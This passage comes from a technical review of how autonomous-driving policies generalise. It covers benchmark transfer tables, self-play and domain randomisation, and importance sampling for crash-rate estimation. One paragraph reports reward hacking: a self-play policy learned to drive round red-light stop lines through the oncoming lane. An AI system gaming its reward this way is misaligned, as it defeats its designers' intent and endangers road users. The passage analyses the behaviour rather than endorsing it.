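Good scores on familiar scenarios can also be specific to one benchmark. Nguyen and colleagues list HiP-AD at 86.8 on Bench2Drive, slightly ahead of SimLingo (85.1) and TF++ (83.5). On Longest6 v2, whose routes are about 2 km long, HiP-AD scores 7, compared with 22 for SimLingo and 23 for TF++. HiP-AD's training data were optimised for Bench2Drive, which may explain part of its low score on Longest6 v2.

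### Training on one type, testing on another

Abdelhamid and colleagues report a full table of transfer between scenario types, which is rare. Their policies choose manoeuvres, such as changing lane or braking hard, and a fixed controller carries them out. The researchers trained each specialist policy on 1,000 scenarios of one type, then tested every policy on 200 new scenarios of each type and 50 scenes from recorded motorway traffic. A run succeeds if the car reaches its goal, so a failure can be a crash, leaving the road, standing still or running out of time.

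| Training | Recorded traffic | Braking car | Cut-in | Cut-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, holds speed and lane | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| None, random manoeuvres | 64% | 53% | 46% | 24.5% |
| Braking car | 70% | 95.5% | 57.5% | 56.5% |
| Cut-in | 68% | 62.5% | 69.5% | 25.5% |
| Cut-out | 68% | 62.5% | 56% | 61.5% |
| All three types | 70% | 74.5% | 65.5% | 54% |
| Recorded traffic | 88% | 52% | 61.5% | 16% |
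| All three, including easy cases | 76% | 86% | 68% | 60% |
| All three, easy cases and recorded traffic | 82% | 94.5% | 69.5% | 75% |

("Easy cases" are ones in which a car that holds its speed and lane reaches the goal.)

The policy trained on braking cars succeeded in 95.5% of new braking tests, 57.5% of cut-ins and 56.5% of cut-outs. Most of this drop of almost 40 percentage points occurs because cut-ins and cut-outs are harder for these policies to learn. Even the policy trained on cut-ins succeeded in only 69.5% of them, 12 points more than the braking policy. The policy trained on cut-outs succeeded in 61.5% of them, 5 points more than the braking policy.

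The braking policy scored about the same on cut-ins (57.5%) and cut-outs (56.5%), but its training transferred much better to cut-outs. On cut-ins, braking training added 11.5 points to the random policy's score, about half the 23.5 added by specialist training. On cut-outs, it added 32 points, 86% of the 37 added by specialist training. A likely reason is that a cut-out reveals a car that is braking hard, which is close to what the braking policy had practised. The policy trained on cut-ins scored 25.5% on cut-outs, only 1 point above the random policy.

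The policy trained on recorded traffic succeeded in 44 of the 50 recorded scenes, while a car that never changed speed or lane succeeded in 46. The policy also did worse than random on cut-outs, and it may have learned little more than to keep going.

### How much of this could be chance?

If a policy's true success rate is $p$ and the tester runs $n$ independent scenarios, the standard error of the measured rate is

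$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of measurements fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. A result of 57.5% in 200 tests has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the margin is about 7 points either way. For a result of 95.5%, the margin is about 3 points. With only 50 tests, the margin is 13 points for a result of 70% and 7.5 points for 92%. The two-scene difference between the policy trained on recorded traffic and the car that did nothing is therefore no evidence that either is better.

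Comparing two policies adds the uncertainty of both:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2}$$

The braking policy lost 12 points on cut-ins, with a margin of error of about 9, so the loss is probably real but could be from 3 to 21 points. It lost 5 points on cut-outs, with a margin of almost 10, so that loss could easily be zero. It beat random manoeuvres on cut-ins by 11.5 points, but the true advantage could be as small as 2. Measuring a success rate near 50% to within 2 points would require about 2,400 scenarios.

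These margins are somewhat too wide for comparing policies, because all the policies faced the same scenarios. A tester who knows which runs each policy passed can compare them scenario by scenario, which largely cancels out differences in difficulty. But the margins leave out luck in training. The transfer table gives one figure per policy, and the same policy retrained from another random starting point might score differently. In a separate experiment with ten training runs per learning method, the method used to train the policies in this table was among the more consistent.

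### One change at a time

*Fail2Drive*, by Gerstenecker and colleagues, is the clearest paired test so far. It has 100 pairs of short routes in Town13 and 17 new classes of scenario. In one class, an animal crosses the road in place of a pedestrian. In another, the car ahead brakes hard with its brake lights disabled, which would reveal whether a policy had learned to watch the lights instead of the gap. Both routes in a pair are in the same place, so training in Town13 cannot by itself explain a difference in performance between them.

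The researchers ran seven learned policies three times each. In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) give results for five more, including their own. Their policy adds a small network to SimLingo that decides when the policy should describe the scene in words before acting. The table shows the share of routes each policy completed successfully.

| Policy | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Relative fall |
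|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| ORION | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TF++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| AlignDrive | 75.7% | 62.7% | 17.2% |
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | 17.6% |
| BLUE | 84.0% | 59.0% | 29.8% |
| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | 24.3% |
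| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | 21.1% |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The original seven policies lost an average of 22.8% of their success rate on changed routes, or 15 percentage points. The five later policies perform better on both familiar and changed routes, but their average relative loss is almost the same, at 22.0%. BridgeDrive, the best of them, fails 5% of familiar routes and 25% of changed ones.

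The ranking also changed. PlanT 2.0 led the original seven on familiar routes, 6.5 points ahead of TF++, but was 3.1 points behind TF++ on the changed routes. With 300 runs per policy, the margin of error on that difference is about 8 points, so TF++ may not be better there. Even so, PlanT 2.0's lead on familiar routes was not a good reason to expect the same lead elsewhere.

The rule-based expert shows that nearly all the changed routes are solvable. Like PlanT 2.0, it receives the exact position of every object, and its designers extended its rules to cover the new scenarios. Its small drop in performance therefore doesn't show how hard these routes would be for a competent driver who had never seen similar ones.

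### Blocked roads and painted walls

The largest losses came when the policy had to do something it had rarely or never practised. In one class of scenarios, lorries, vans or hay bales block the whole road for 60 seconds, and the correct response is to stop and wait. Gerstenecker and colleagues scored the policies by the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate, which is zero if either is zero. PlanT 2.0's combined score fell by 69.5% and TF++'s by 26.7%. In one run, TF++ detected a vehicle across the road and still planned to continue at full speed.

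Another class puts a wall across the road. Four of the five walls show a picture of a road, and the fifth is plain brick. SimLingo planned a path along the pictured road and correctly identified a car in the image. The scores of the four strongest original policies fell from about 100 to 0. These include TF++, whose laser scanner measures the distance to the wall regardless of what is printed on it. A combined score of 0 means that no run succeeded, so the policies must have failed at the brick wall too, and the misleading pictures can't be the whole explanation.

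Slow pedestrians walking along the lane caused similar problems. SimLingo hit them in 87% of runs, and its written descriptions often mentioned a car or cyclist that wasn't there. It had been trained to follow vehicles, but this did not transfer to following pedestrians.

Policies also depended on different details of the same familiar scene. PlanT 2.0 failed to steer round roadworks when the cones were missing, whereas TF++ dropped from 33 to 0 when the main warning sign was missing. A test that removed only the cones or only the sign would have made one of the policies look robust.

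### What the pairs leave uncertain

Some twins require much the same driving, such as an animal and a pedestrian, or a car with and without brake lights. But the familiar twin of a blocked road is the same road with no obstacle, so the fall in performance reflects both the unfamiliar scene and the fact that stopping and waiting is harder than driving along an open road. A third version, with a familiar obstacle that also requires a complete stop, would help separate the two effects.

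Some of the losses depend on scoring details. When snow or stickers covered part of a stop sign, SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios. It still stopped for the signs, but further back from the line, which CARLA penalised. Relative changes are also unreliable when a policy's initial score is low. UniAD's combined score for steering round obstacles rose by 84% on the changed routes, but only to 13 out of 100.

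The 100 pairs cover 17 classes, or about six pairs per class, so one route can change a class's success rate by about 17 points. Repeating a route three times adds no new roads or obstacles. The overall loss is therefore much better established than the loss in any single class.

An average over classes can also hide a serious weakness. BridgeDrive has the highest success rate on the changed routes, but in the tests by Bulat and colleagues it never stopped at a gap too narrow for the car. Only two of the 17 classes in *Fail2Drive* block the road completely, so a policy could fail every run in both and still have the highest average success rate.

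Bulat and colleagues propose a measure called decision accuracy, which makes this harder. It averages how often the policy passes cleanly where it can and how often it stops where it should. A policy that always stops gets 0.5, and one that always drives on gets at most 0.5. Across the narrowing gap between parked cars and two sets of left turns through oncoming traffic, BridgeDrive scored 0.26. TFv6 scored 0.60, the best result for a learned policy, and the rule-based expert scored 0.74.

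The left turns also show how narrowly a learned behaviour can apply. TFv6 stopped in all 12 runs where the gap between parked cars was too narrow, but it waited in only 6 of the 29 runs where the gaps in oncoming traffic were too short. The threshold for "too short" is partly a convention because it includes a half-second safety margin, but the same policies ranked best and worst with any margin from 0 to 1 second.

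### Unfamiliar roads that were easier

A policy can do better on unfamiliar roads than on familiar ones, as in the Parma study described earlier, *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving*. The average speed in training was 23 km/h, while the ten held-out sections included motorways and had speeds of up to 90 km/h. The policy collided in 3.75% of runs on the familiar sections and 2.75% on the unfamiliar ones. It stayed on the road surface in 93.75% of runs on the familiar sections and 98% on the unfamiliar ones.

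The study gives a sensible explanation. Motorways have fewer tight turns and junctions, and fewer close encounters with aggressive drivers. Most of the collisions happened when another car ran into the ego vehicle from behind or cut in with too little room, so the collision rate depended heavily on the surrounding traffic. The difference could also be chance. The study describes 400 familiar and 100 unfamiliar runs, and about three collisions in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 1 to 8.5%. (A rate of 2.75% isn't a whole number of collisions in 100 runs, so the reported figures don't quite fit together.)

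The policy had more trouble staying in the centre of its lane at motorway speeds, which none of the reported measures capture. Braking may be a more serious problem. The policy's view extends 96 m ahead, and its training examples never brake harder than 3 m/s², a rate at which stopping from 90 km/h takes 104 m. To avoid a stationary queue at that speed, it would have to brake harder than in any of its training examples or steer around the queue.

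A low collision rate on these ten sections is therefore weak evidence about emergency braking on a motorway. To measure how much unfamiliarity worsened the policy's driving, the tester would need separate results for streets and motorways, and would also need to run a second policy, trained on motorways, on the same held-out sections.

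## Does more varied training in simulation make policies generalise better?

Training policies in more varied conditions is easy in simulation, and it seems to prepare them well for new roads. It prepares them less well for drivers who behave differently from those in training, and it can't teach a policy to follow rules that its reward leaves out.

### From more maps to generated worlds

MetaDrive, a simulator that Quanyi Li, Zhenghao Peng and colleagues released in 2021, provided early evidence that more varied training helps. It uses procedural generation to make maps, choosing road pieces such as bends, forks and roundabouts, giving them random dimensions and joining them up. The researchers trained policies on different numbers of maps, then tested them on held-out maps. Policies trained on only a few maps drove well on those but often failed on new ones, and success on the new maps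 rose with the number of training maps. The same generator made all the maps, so the test maps contained the same types of road pieces in new arrangements. ScenarioNet (2023), from some of the same researchers, added variety from real traffic by converting several collections of recorded drives into one format.

Newer generators vary much more than the road. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, describe one that can turn a single map into a practically unlimited number of training runs:

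1. The program loads the lanes and junctions of a real or synthetic map, without any recorded traffic.
2. It puts vehicles at random points on the lanes and tries again if two overlap or one breaks a traffic rule. It can pack in more vehicles than the original recording contained.
3. It gives each vehicle a destination, but hides it from 30% of them so that the policy also learns to drive without one.
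4. It adds road users that the policy doesn't control, including IDM cars with cautious or assertive settings, parked lorries, crashed cars, roadworks and jaywalking pedestrians.
5. It starts the traffic lights. By default, each stop line changes colour independently, so two crossing streams of traffic can both have a green light.
6. It draws random values for each vehicle's size, its acceleration and steering limits, and the weights in its reward.

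Varying the simulator's own settings, as in step 6, is known as domain randomisation. If $\xi$ stands for all the values drawn for a run, training increases the total reward averaged over many draws:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

A policy that relies on one value does badly on this average. The policy in the braking example brakes for a stationary car at a TTC of 1.2 s, which at 50 km/h is early enough only if the car can brake at 7.7 m/s² or more. If each training run draws the braking limit uniformly from 5 to 9 m/s², this policy crashes in about two-thirds of runs, so training raises its threshold towards 1.7 s. If the policy can't sense the grip, it will brake earlier on dry roads too. Even 1.7 s would be too late on packed snow, where a braking limit of 2 m/s² would require a threshold of 3.8 s.

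Wu and colleagues tell the policy its vehicle's limits so it can adjust to them, whereas Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, hide them. They trained policies on a map of the Estonian city of Tartu, where they hope to use them, and made each simulated vehicle steer and accelerate up to 10% more or less than the policy commanded. Policies trained without this variation steered too much or too little in CARLA, whose cars respond differently, and made no meaningful progress. This is good evidence that randomisation helps with unfamiliar vehicle behaviour. The researchers also varied the friction coefficient from 0.7 to 1.3, but packed snow, which is common in Estonia, has a coefficient far below that range.

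### Ten thousand years of practice

GigaFlow, which Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues describe in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), is the best-known attempt to achieve generalisation by combining variety and scale. It simulates 42 years of driving per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors, so its ten days of training amount to about 10,000 years. One network, trained without any human driving data, drives all the moving vehicles, which differ in size and in how they steer and accelerate. Their reward weights also differ, so the same network has to drive cautiously in one car and aggressively in another.

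The resulting policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. Sisask and colleagues give the distance as more than 3 million km, which implies an average speed of about 20 km/h. However, the test used self-play, so the figure shows how reliably the policy drives among copies of itself, not how well it generalises.

GigaFlow's benchmark results are more informative. On val14, a set of 1,118 scenes from the nuPlan collection of recorded drives, it scored 93.8 out of 100 in traffic made up of IDM cars, compared with 77.3 for an ego vehicle that also followed the IDM. Both the roads and the drivers were new to GigaFlow. It did about as well on three CARLA benchmarks, but its training maps were variants of CARLA's, so those results are weaker evidence of how well it handles new roads.

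Sisask and colleagues followed the same general approach with far less computing power and got much worse results. They trained two small networks for 8 to 10 days each on one graphics processor. One was a Deep Sets network, which summarises nearby objects as an unordered set, and the other was a Transformer, which can relate each object to the others.

| | GigaFlow | Tartu, Transformer | Tartu, Deep Sets |
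|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated experience | About 10,000 years | 57 years | 630 years |
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0, driving score | 93 | 29 | 30 |
| LAV routes in CARLA, driving score | 99 | 17 | 27 |
| Longest6 in CARLA, driving score | 92 | 23 | 18 |
| Waymo recordings with IDM traffic, runs with a collision | 0.43% | 2.20% | 4.32% |

The difference in experience doesn't explain these results very well. The Transformer trained on an eleventh as much experience as the Deep Sets network but had half its collision rate on the Waymo recordings. Making the networks larger had little effect in preliminary experiments. Unfamiliar roads probably explain some of the gap, since the Tartu policies sometimes stopped halfway through tight turns in CARLA even when they had room to finish.

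In CARLA, the Transformer hit other vehicles about as rarely as GigaFlow did, so collisions explain little of the difference between them. On the Leaderboard routes, the Transformer completed an average of 84% of each route, but penalties for infractions reduced its score to 29. Many of those penalties were for running red lights and stop signs, which suggests that the reward contributed to the low score.

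### What the reward leaves out

Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 110 red-light violations. In about 84% of them, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed. CARLA counts this as a violation if the car has not fully entered the junction, but the training reward penalised only touching a red line.

The other 16% were more worrying. The simulator drew each stop line across the approach lane only, and the policy had learned to drive round it through the oncoming lane. This is reward hacking, which means collecting the reward in a way its designers didn't intend. More varied maps would not have prevented it, because the trick works at any junction with the same kind of line. But GigaFlow almost never ran red lights, and Sisask and colleagues believe its reward was very similar, so the reward can't be the whole explanation.

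The Tartu policies also had no incentive to stop at stop signs, because the map doesn't distinguish them from the much more common give-way signs. In 62% of 117 violations, the policy had nobody to give way to. In 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

Benchmark scores can hide the harm from such a gap. In *DriveZero* (2026), researchers at the carmaker Xiaomi added a penalty for running red lights to a policy's training. Violations fell from 3.88% to 2.03%, but scores also fell on all six nuPlan tests, by 1.2 to 3.1 points. The scores fell because nuPlan doesn't count these violations, so a developer who relied on the score alone would remove the penalty.

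### Drivers who don't make room

Self-play can also produce habits that work only among copies of the policy. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 junctions and roundabouts where one copy arrived on the main road and another from a side road with a stop line. The two would have collided if neither slowed. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the runs. Hiding the stop line from the policy changed the outcome in only one run.

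The copies had evidently developed their own rule for who goes first. It works as long as everyone uses it, but people on a main road expect the other car to wait. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, call such conventions effective but alien, and *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained this way may be unable to coordinate safely with people. The problem also appeared in CARLA, where the Tartu policy would pull out to pass a car, meet an oncoming one and stop, and then neither driver did anything to resolve the standoff.

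This fits the earlier finding by Distelzweig and colleagues that self-play policies cause about ten times as many collisions when driving among IDM cars as among their own copies. Adding more copies doesn't help if they drive the same way. Wu and colleagues therefore mix in cars that follow the IDM or a rule-based planner. Training can also reward some of the copies for making driving harder for the others.

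Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, tried this. In each run, half the vehicles drive normally and the other half also earn a reward for confusing their neighbours. To measure confusion, the program runs a vehicle's network five times with random parts switched off. The more the five answers disagree, the higher the vehicle's uncertainty $U$. A probing vehicle's extra reward is the average rise in uncertainty among its three nearest neighbours:

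$$R = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\big(U_j(t) - U_j(t-1)\big)$$

The probing vehicles are rewarded for a rise in a neighbour's uncertainty. If they were rewarded for its level, they could just drive up to a neighbour that was already uncertain. As the normal drivers adapt to one kind of disruption, their uncertainty falls and the probing vehicles have to find another. In tests, the policy always drives normally.

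Marvi and colleagues trained policies on Waymo recordings. They then tested them on unseen Waymo scenes and, without further training, on nuPlan and Argoverse 2, another collection of recorded drives. They also tried randomising three reward weights, as GigaFlow does. Each table entry gives the score, then the share of runs with a collision.

| Test scenes | Plain self-play | With probing vehicles | With random reward weights |
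|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 99.29 / 1.92% | 99.41 / 2.25% | 94.70 / 4.60% |
| nuPlan | 97.97 / 9.61% | 99.12 / 9.53% | 91.82 / 10.95% |
| Argoverse 2 | 78.03 / 9.66% | 82.39 / 9.84% | 69.44 / 11.21% |

All the policies trained for the same number of steps, so extra experience can't explain the higher scores with probing vehicles. The gain is larger on the unfamiliar collections, which is consistent with variety improving generalisation. The policy mainly got better at reaching its destination, while collision rates barely differ on nuPlan and are slightly worse on the other two.

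The scores are hard to interpret. Marvi and colleagues define the score as the percentage of runs that reach the goal without a collision. Collisions occurred in 9.53% of nuPlan runs, so the score could be at most 90.47, and they must have calculated the reported 99.12 some other way. The nuPlan and Argoverse tests also used log replay, which inflates the collision rates.

Randomising the reward weights made every result worse, which seems to contradict GigaFlow's success. Scale may explain the difference. Marvi and colleagues trained for 1.5 billion steps, which at ten steps a second is less than five years of driving, and their network had about an eighth as many parameters as GigaFlow's. A small network trained this briefly may be unable to learn several driving styles without getting worse at all of them.

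The Xiaomi researchers compared training with and without self-play more directly. Their main policy, DriveRL, trained without self-play, in traffic made up of replayed recordings and IDM cars. It averaged 93.01 over six nuPlan tests. The best of four self-play versions averaged 93.11, and the others averaged 92.24 to 92.40. The two kinds of training also differed in length and in the number of parallel simulations, and each figure comes from the best checkpoint, so a difference of 0.1 points doesn't show that either kind is better.

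Adding disturbances during training didn't raise the scores either. The best self-play version's average fell to 92.29 when training included gaps in the record of past movements, noise in the vehicle's response and sudden braking by the car ahead. The researchers attribute self-play's poor results to the benchmark, where interacting more naturally with the IDM cars doesn't improve the score. They still used self-play for the version they run on real roads.

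This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the evidence from GigaFlow. On val14 with IDM traffic, DriveRL scored 94.25 without self-play, compared with 93.8 for GigaFlow and 94.19 for TerraZero. If policies score nearly the same with or without self-play, a high score on this test isn't evidence that self-play prepares a policy for unfamiliar drivers.

### Policies that see through cameras

All these policies receive the exact positions of the vehicles around them. The practical reason, according to *Pictura* (2026), is that self-play takes billions of steps, and simulators that render realistic images are much too slow for that. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) works around this problem in three stages.

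First, the researchers train a teacher by self-play for 25 billion steps, using exact positions. Next, a student learns from simple pictures in which vehicles are boxes and lanes are flat strips. The student drives every vehicle in the scene, and the teacher supplies the path it would take from each situation the student gets into. The student therefore practises recovering from its own mistakes. Finally, they retrain the image-processing part of the student's network on real photographs paired with box pictures of the same scenes, leaving the path-planning part unchanged.

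HUGSIM, the simulator used to test the student, reconstructs real streets from four collections of recordings. The student had trained on a different collection, so the test changed both the roads and the appearance of the scene. In a comparison that separates the sources of the improvement, a simpler version of the student scored 18.6 with plain imitation, 30.1 when it learned from the teacher while controlling only the ego vehicle, and 33.2 with full self-play.

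Closed-loop practice thus produced most of the 14.6-point gain over imitation, and self-play added only 3.1 points. Even those points may not be due to more varied traffic, because every vehicle in self-play supplies training examples, so the student gets more of them. In the last stage, removing the step that makes the network process photographs and box pictures alike lowered the score from 33.2 to 18.5, a drop about as large as the whole gain over imitation.

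The full version of Rowe and colleagues' student policy scored 38.5, while the same kind of network trained to imitate human drivers scored 35.7. Xiaomi's camera-based policy, DriveZero, learned from a teacher trained without self-play and scored 39.4. DriveZero and Rowe and colleagues' student differ in too many other ways to tell from their scores whether self-play helped.

HUGSIM also shows how an average can hide the effect of more varied training. Both the human-imitating policy and DriveZero have versions trained with additional simulated scenes from the SimScale collection. HUGSIM's scenarios have four difficulty levels, and other drivers are most aggressive at the "Extreme" level.

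| HUGSIM score | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human drivers | 73.3 | 34.6 | 18.8 | 32.5 | 35.7 |
| The same, with SimScale scenes | 64.8 | 50.3 | 16.8 | 25.8 | 38.1 |
| DriveZero | 78.5 | 47.2 | 16.0 | 28.7 | 39.4 |
| DriveZero, with SimScale scenes | 81.9 | 60.5 | 24.7 | 27.6 | 46.6 |

The extra scenes raised both averages, but the imitating policy improved only at the Medium level and got worse at the other three. DriveZero improved at every level except Extreme, which has the most aggressive drivers. The Xiaomi researchers attribute DriveZero's gains to their teacher, which can work out a sensible path in an artificial scene.

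Box pictures also limit what a student can learn to handle. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that these pictures can't represent debris, unusual obstacles, weather or lighting. These are some of the things most likely to differ from a camera-based policy's training data.

### Is broad training enough?

In a transfer experiment, Wu and colleagues trained five policies on different sets of roads: the Waymo collection, all the nuPlan cities, the US cities in nuPlan, Las Vegas alone, and five synthetic CARLA towns. They then tested every policy on Waymo scenes and on four nuPlan cities. Average safety scores ranged only from 0.722 to 0.740, and no policy did consistently better on the roads it had trained on. The policy trained on the CARLA towns scored lowest, but it was less than 0.02 behind every other policy, including the Waymo policy, which had trained on 487,000 scenes.

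Four of the five policies had trained only on right-hand traffic, but Singapore, which drives on the left, was among their best test cities. They had apparently learned to follow the direction of the lanes they were given, whichever side of the road those were on.

This result looks very different from MetaDrive's, where more maps clearly helped, possibly because a whole town contains many kinds of junction, and random starting points and destinations expose a policy to all of them. Wu and colleagues credit their randomisation, but all five policies were trained with it, so the experiment shows only that the choice of maps made little difference. To show that randomisation was responsible, they would also need to train a policy without it.

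The experiment could also have missed a modest advantage for policies tested in the conditions they were trained in. Each average covers about 500 scenes. If each scene were scored as pass or fail, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, more than twice the difference between the best and worst policies. The other vehicles in the safety test replayed their logged movements, so it didn't test how policies handle unfamiliar reactions from other drivers.

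InterPlan tested TerraZero on new versions of scenario types included in its training. The benchmark alters nuPlan scenes to add roadworks, accident sites, jaywalkers and other rare situations. TerraZero's training worlds also contain roadworks, crashed cars and jaywalkers, and Wu and colleagues say that InterPlan's scenes resemble its training scenarios. TerraZero scored 70.87 on the 80 InterPlan scenarios, compared with 63.66 for the best earlier planner and 42 for PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that scores 92.13 on val14. Similarly, the policy that Abdelhamid and colleagues trained on their broadest mix beat their cut-out specialist on cut-outs, but that mix included cut-outs.

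The opposing view is that broad training replaces some failures with others. At HUGSIM's Extreme level, Rowe and colleagues' student scored 21.6, below the 32.5 of the policy that imitated human drivers. The student gave way to aggressive drivers and often got stuck, while the imitating policy drove fast enough to get away from them. When the student collided, it was travelling at 1.95 m/s on average, compared with 5.27 m/s for the imitating policy. Slower collisions are safer, but a car that stops whenever someone pushes in may be of little use in a busy city. TerraZero has a similar weakness on the full set of 335 InterPlan scenarios, where it scored 95.5 for avoiding at-fault collisions but only 67.1 for progress.

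Both views fit the evidence, because they concern different kinds of unfamiliar situation. Developers can add any hazard they think of to the generator, and policies then seem to handle new versions of it on new roads fairly well. None of these studies shows that training on many hazards prepares a policy for one the generator leaves out. Wu and colleagues could test this with their existing tools by removing crashed vehicles from training and then running the policy on InterPlan's accident sites.

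## How can a small library estimate a crash rate?

Benchmarks contain far more difficult situations than ordinary driving, so a policy that fails a quarter of a benchmark's routes would crash on fewer than a quarter of its journeys. To turn test results into a crash rate, the tester also has to know how often each scenario occurs in ordinary driving. Then a few dozen well-chosen tests can sometimes replace millions of random ones. This reduction depends on a model of traffic and a guess about which situations the vehicle handles badly, and either can be wrong.

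### Why random driving takes so long

The direct method is to let cars drive and count the crashes. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far they would have to go. If a car fails with probability $F$ in each mile, its chance of driving $n$ miles without a failure is $(1-F)^n$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than $F$, the tester needs enough failure-free miles to bring that chance down to 5%:

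$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3}{F}$$

In 2013, US traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that automated cars are no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

A fleet that does have failures needs even more miles, because the precision of a measured rate depends on the number of failures counted. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$ failures.

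| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if it never fails | 275 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if about equal to the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 51 million miles |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion miles | 65 million miles |

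A large fleet can drive enough miles to measure its crash rate, but hardly enough to measure its death rate. The human death rate used as a benchmark also changes over time; in the US it was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. After a substantial change to the policy, the count of miles has to start again. A simulator covers the distance faster, but it still uses nearly all its computing time on uneventful traffic.

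### Testing rare cases more often

Importance sampling avoids most of that waste. Let $P(x)$ be the exposure of a concrete scenario $x$, meaning its share of all scenarios of its type in ordinary driving, and let $f(x)$ be the probability that the vehicle crashes in it. The crash rate is

$$\mu = \sum_x P(x)\,f(x)$$

Random driving draws scenarios according to $P$. The tester can draw them from a different distribution $q$ that favours dangerous ones. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ leaves the sum unchanged:

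$$\mu = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)$$

This is now an average over scenarios drawn from $q$, so the tester can estimate it from $n$ tests:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,I_i$$

Here $I_i$ is 1 if test $i$ ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio $P/q$ is the weight, which *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) calls the likelihood ratio. If the tester runs a scenario 500 times as often as it occurs, each crash in it counts as 1/500 of a crash. The estimate is right on average as long as $q$ gives some chance to every scenario that occurs and could end in a crash.

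Suppose that 0.1% of all cut-ins are very close, and that the vehicle crashes in half of those and in none of the rest. The true rate is 0.001 × 0.5, or 5 crashes in 10,000 cut-ins. The tester runs 200 tests and makes half of them very close cut-ins, so each of these has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 50 tests end in a crash. With 50 crashes, the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 200 = 0.0005, which equals the true rate.

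Measuring this rate to within 20% would take about 192,000 random cut-ins, but only about 290 if half of the tests were close cut-ins. Testing only close cut-ins would reduce the number to 96, but the tester would not learn whether the vehicle also crashes in ordinary ones.

The same results can be used to estimate the crash rate in a place where nobody has tested the vehicle. If close cut-ins are twice as common in a new city, their weight doubles to 0.004 and the estimate rises to 10 in 10,000. This method handles one kind of distribution shift, in which familiar situations become more or less frequent. It assumes that the vehicle still crashes in half of the close cut-ins, which might not be true if the new city's roads are icy.

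Reweighting cannot account for a hazard that the traffic model leaves out. Suppose the estimated crash rate is 5 in 10,000 cut-ins, but in 1 more of every 10,000 the other vehicle drops part of its load and the policy always hits it. The true rate is then 6 in 10,000. Running more tests narrows the margin of error but leaves the estimate at 5 in 10,000, because the model gives falling loads a probability of zero.

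These rates are also per cut-in. To get crashes per kilometre, the tester has to multiply them by the number of cut-ins per kilometre, do the same for every other scenario type, and add up the results. The total omits crashes in any scenario type missing from the library.

### Choosing the scenarios

The ideal $q$ would be proportional to $P(x)f(x)$, but $f(x)$ is exactly what the tester doesn't know. Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I*, replace it with the crash probability of a surrogate model, a simple stand-in for the vehicle under test. They define the criticality of a scenario as

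$$V(x) = P(S \mid x)\,P(x)$$

where $S$ is a crash by the surrogate. The first factor measures difficulty and the second exposure. A scenario needs both to matter. Their example is a meteor hitting the car, which is extremely dangerous but so rare that the result would reveal almost nothing about the vehicle's safety.

For cut-ins, *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II* applies the method in four steps:

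1. Measure exposure. The researchers count how many of the 414,770 recorded Michigan cut-ins fall into each of the 3,420 combinations of gap and speed difference.
2. Measure difficulty. They simulate a surrogate in these scenarios. It follows the IDM but brakes at no more than 4 m/s², so it does crash in some of them. Any gap below 1 m counts as a crash.
3. Search for critical scenarios. Criticality is zero almost everywhere, so it gives a search program no hint of which direction to try. The program therefore minimises a different quantity, which adds a scaled version of the shortest time to collision to the scenario's distance from the region of common cut-ins. It does this from 50 starting points. From each critical scenario it finds, it then checks the neighbours, and their neighbours in turn, until it reaches the edge of the critical region.
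4. Keep every scenario with more than an even share (1 in 3,420) of the total criticality.

This leaves 184 of the 3,420 scenarios, or 5.4%. The library of 342 described earlier used the same recordings with a different surrogate. A computer could easily check all 3,420 without a search, but that is impossible for scenarios with many more parameters.

The tester then draws 95% of the tests from the library, in proportion to their criticality, and spreads the other 5% evenly over the scenarios outside it:

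$$q(x) = \begin{cases}(1-\epsilon)\,V(x)/W & \text{in the library}\\ \epsilon/N_{\text{out}} & \text{outside it}\end{cases}$$

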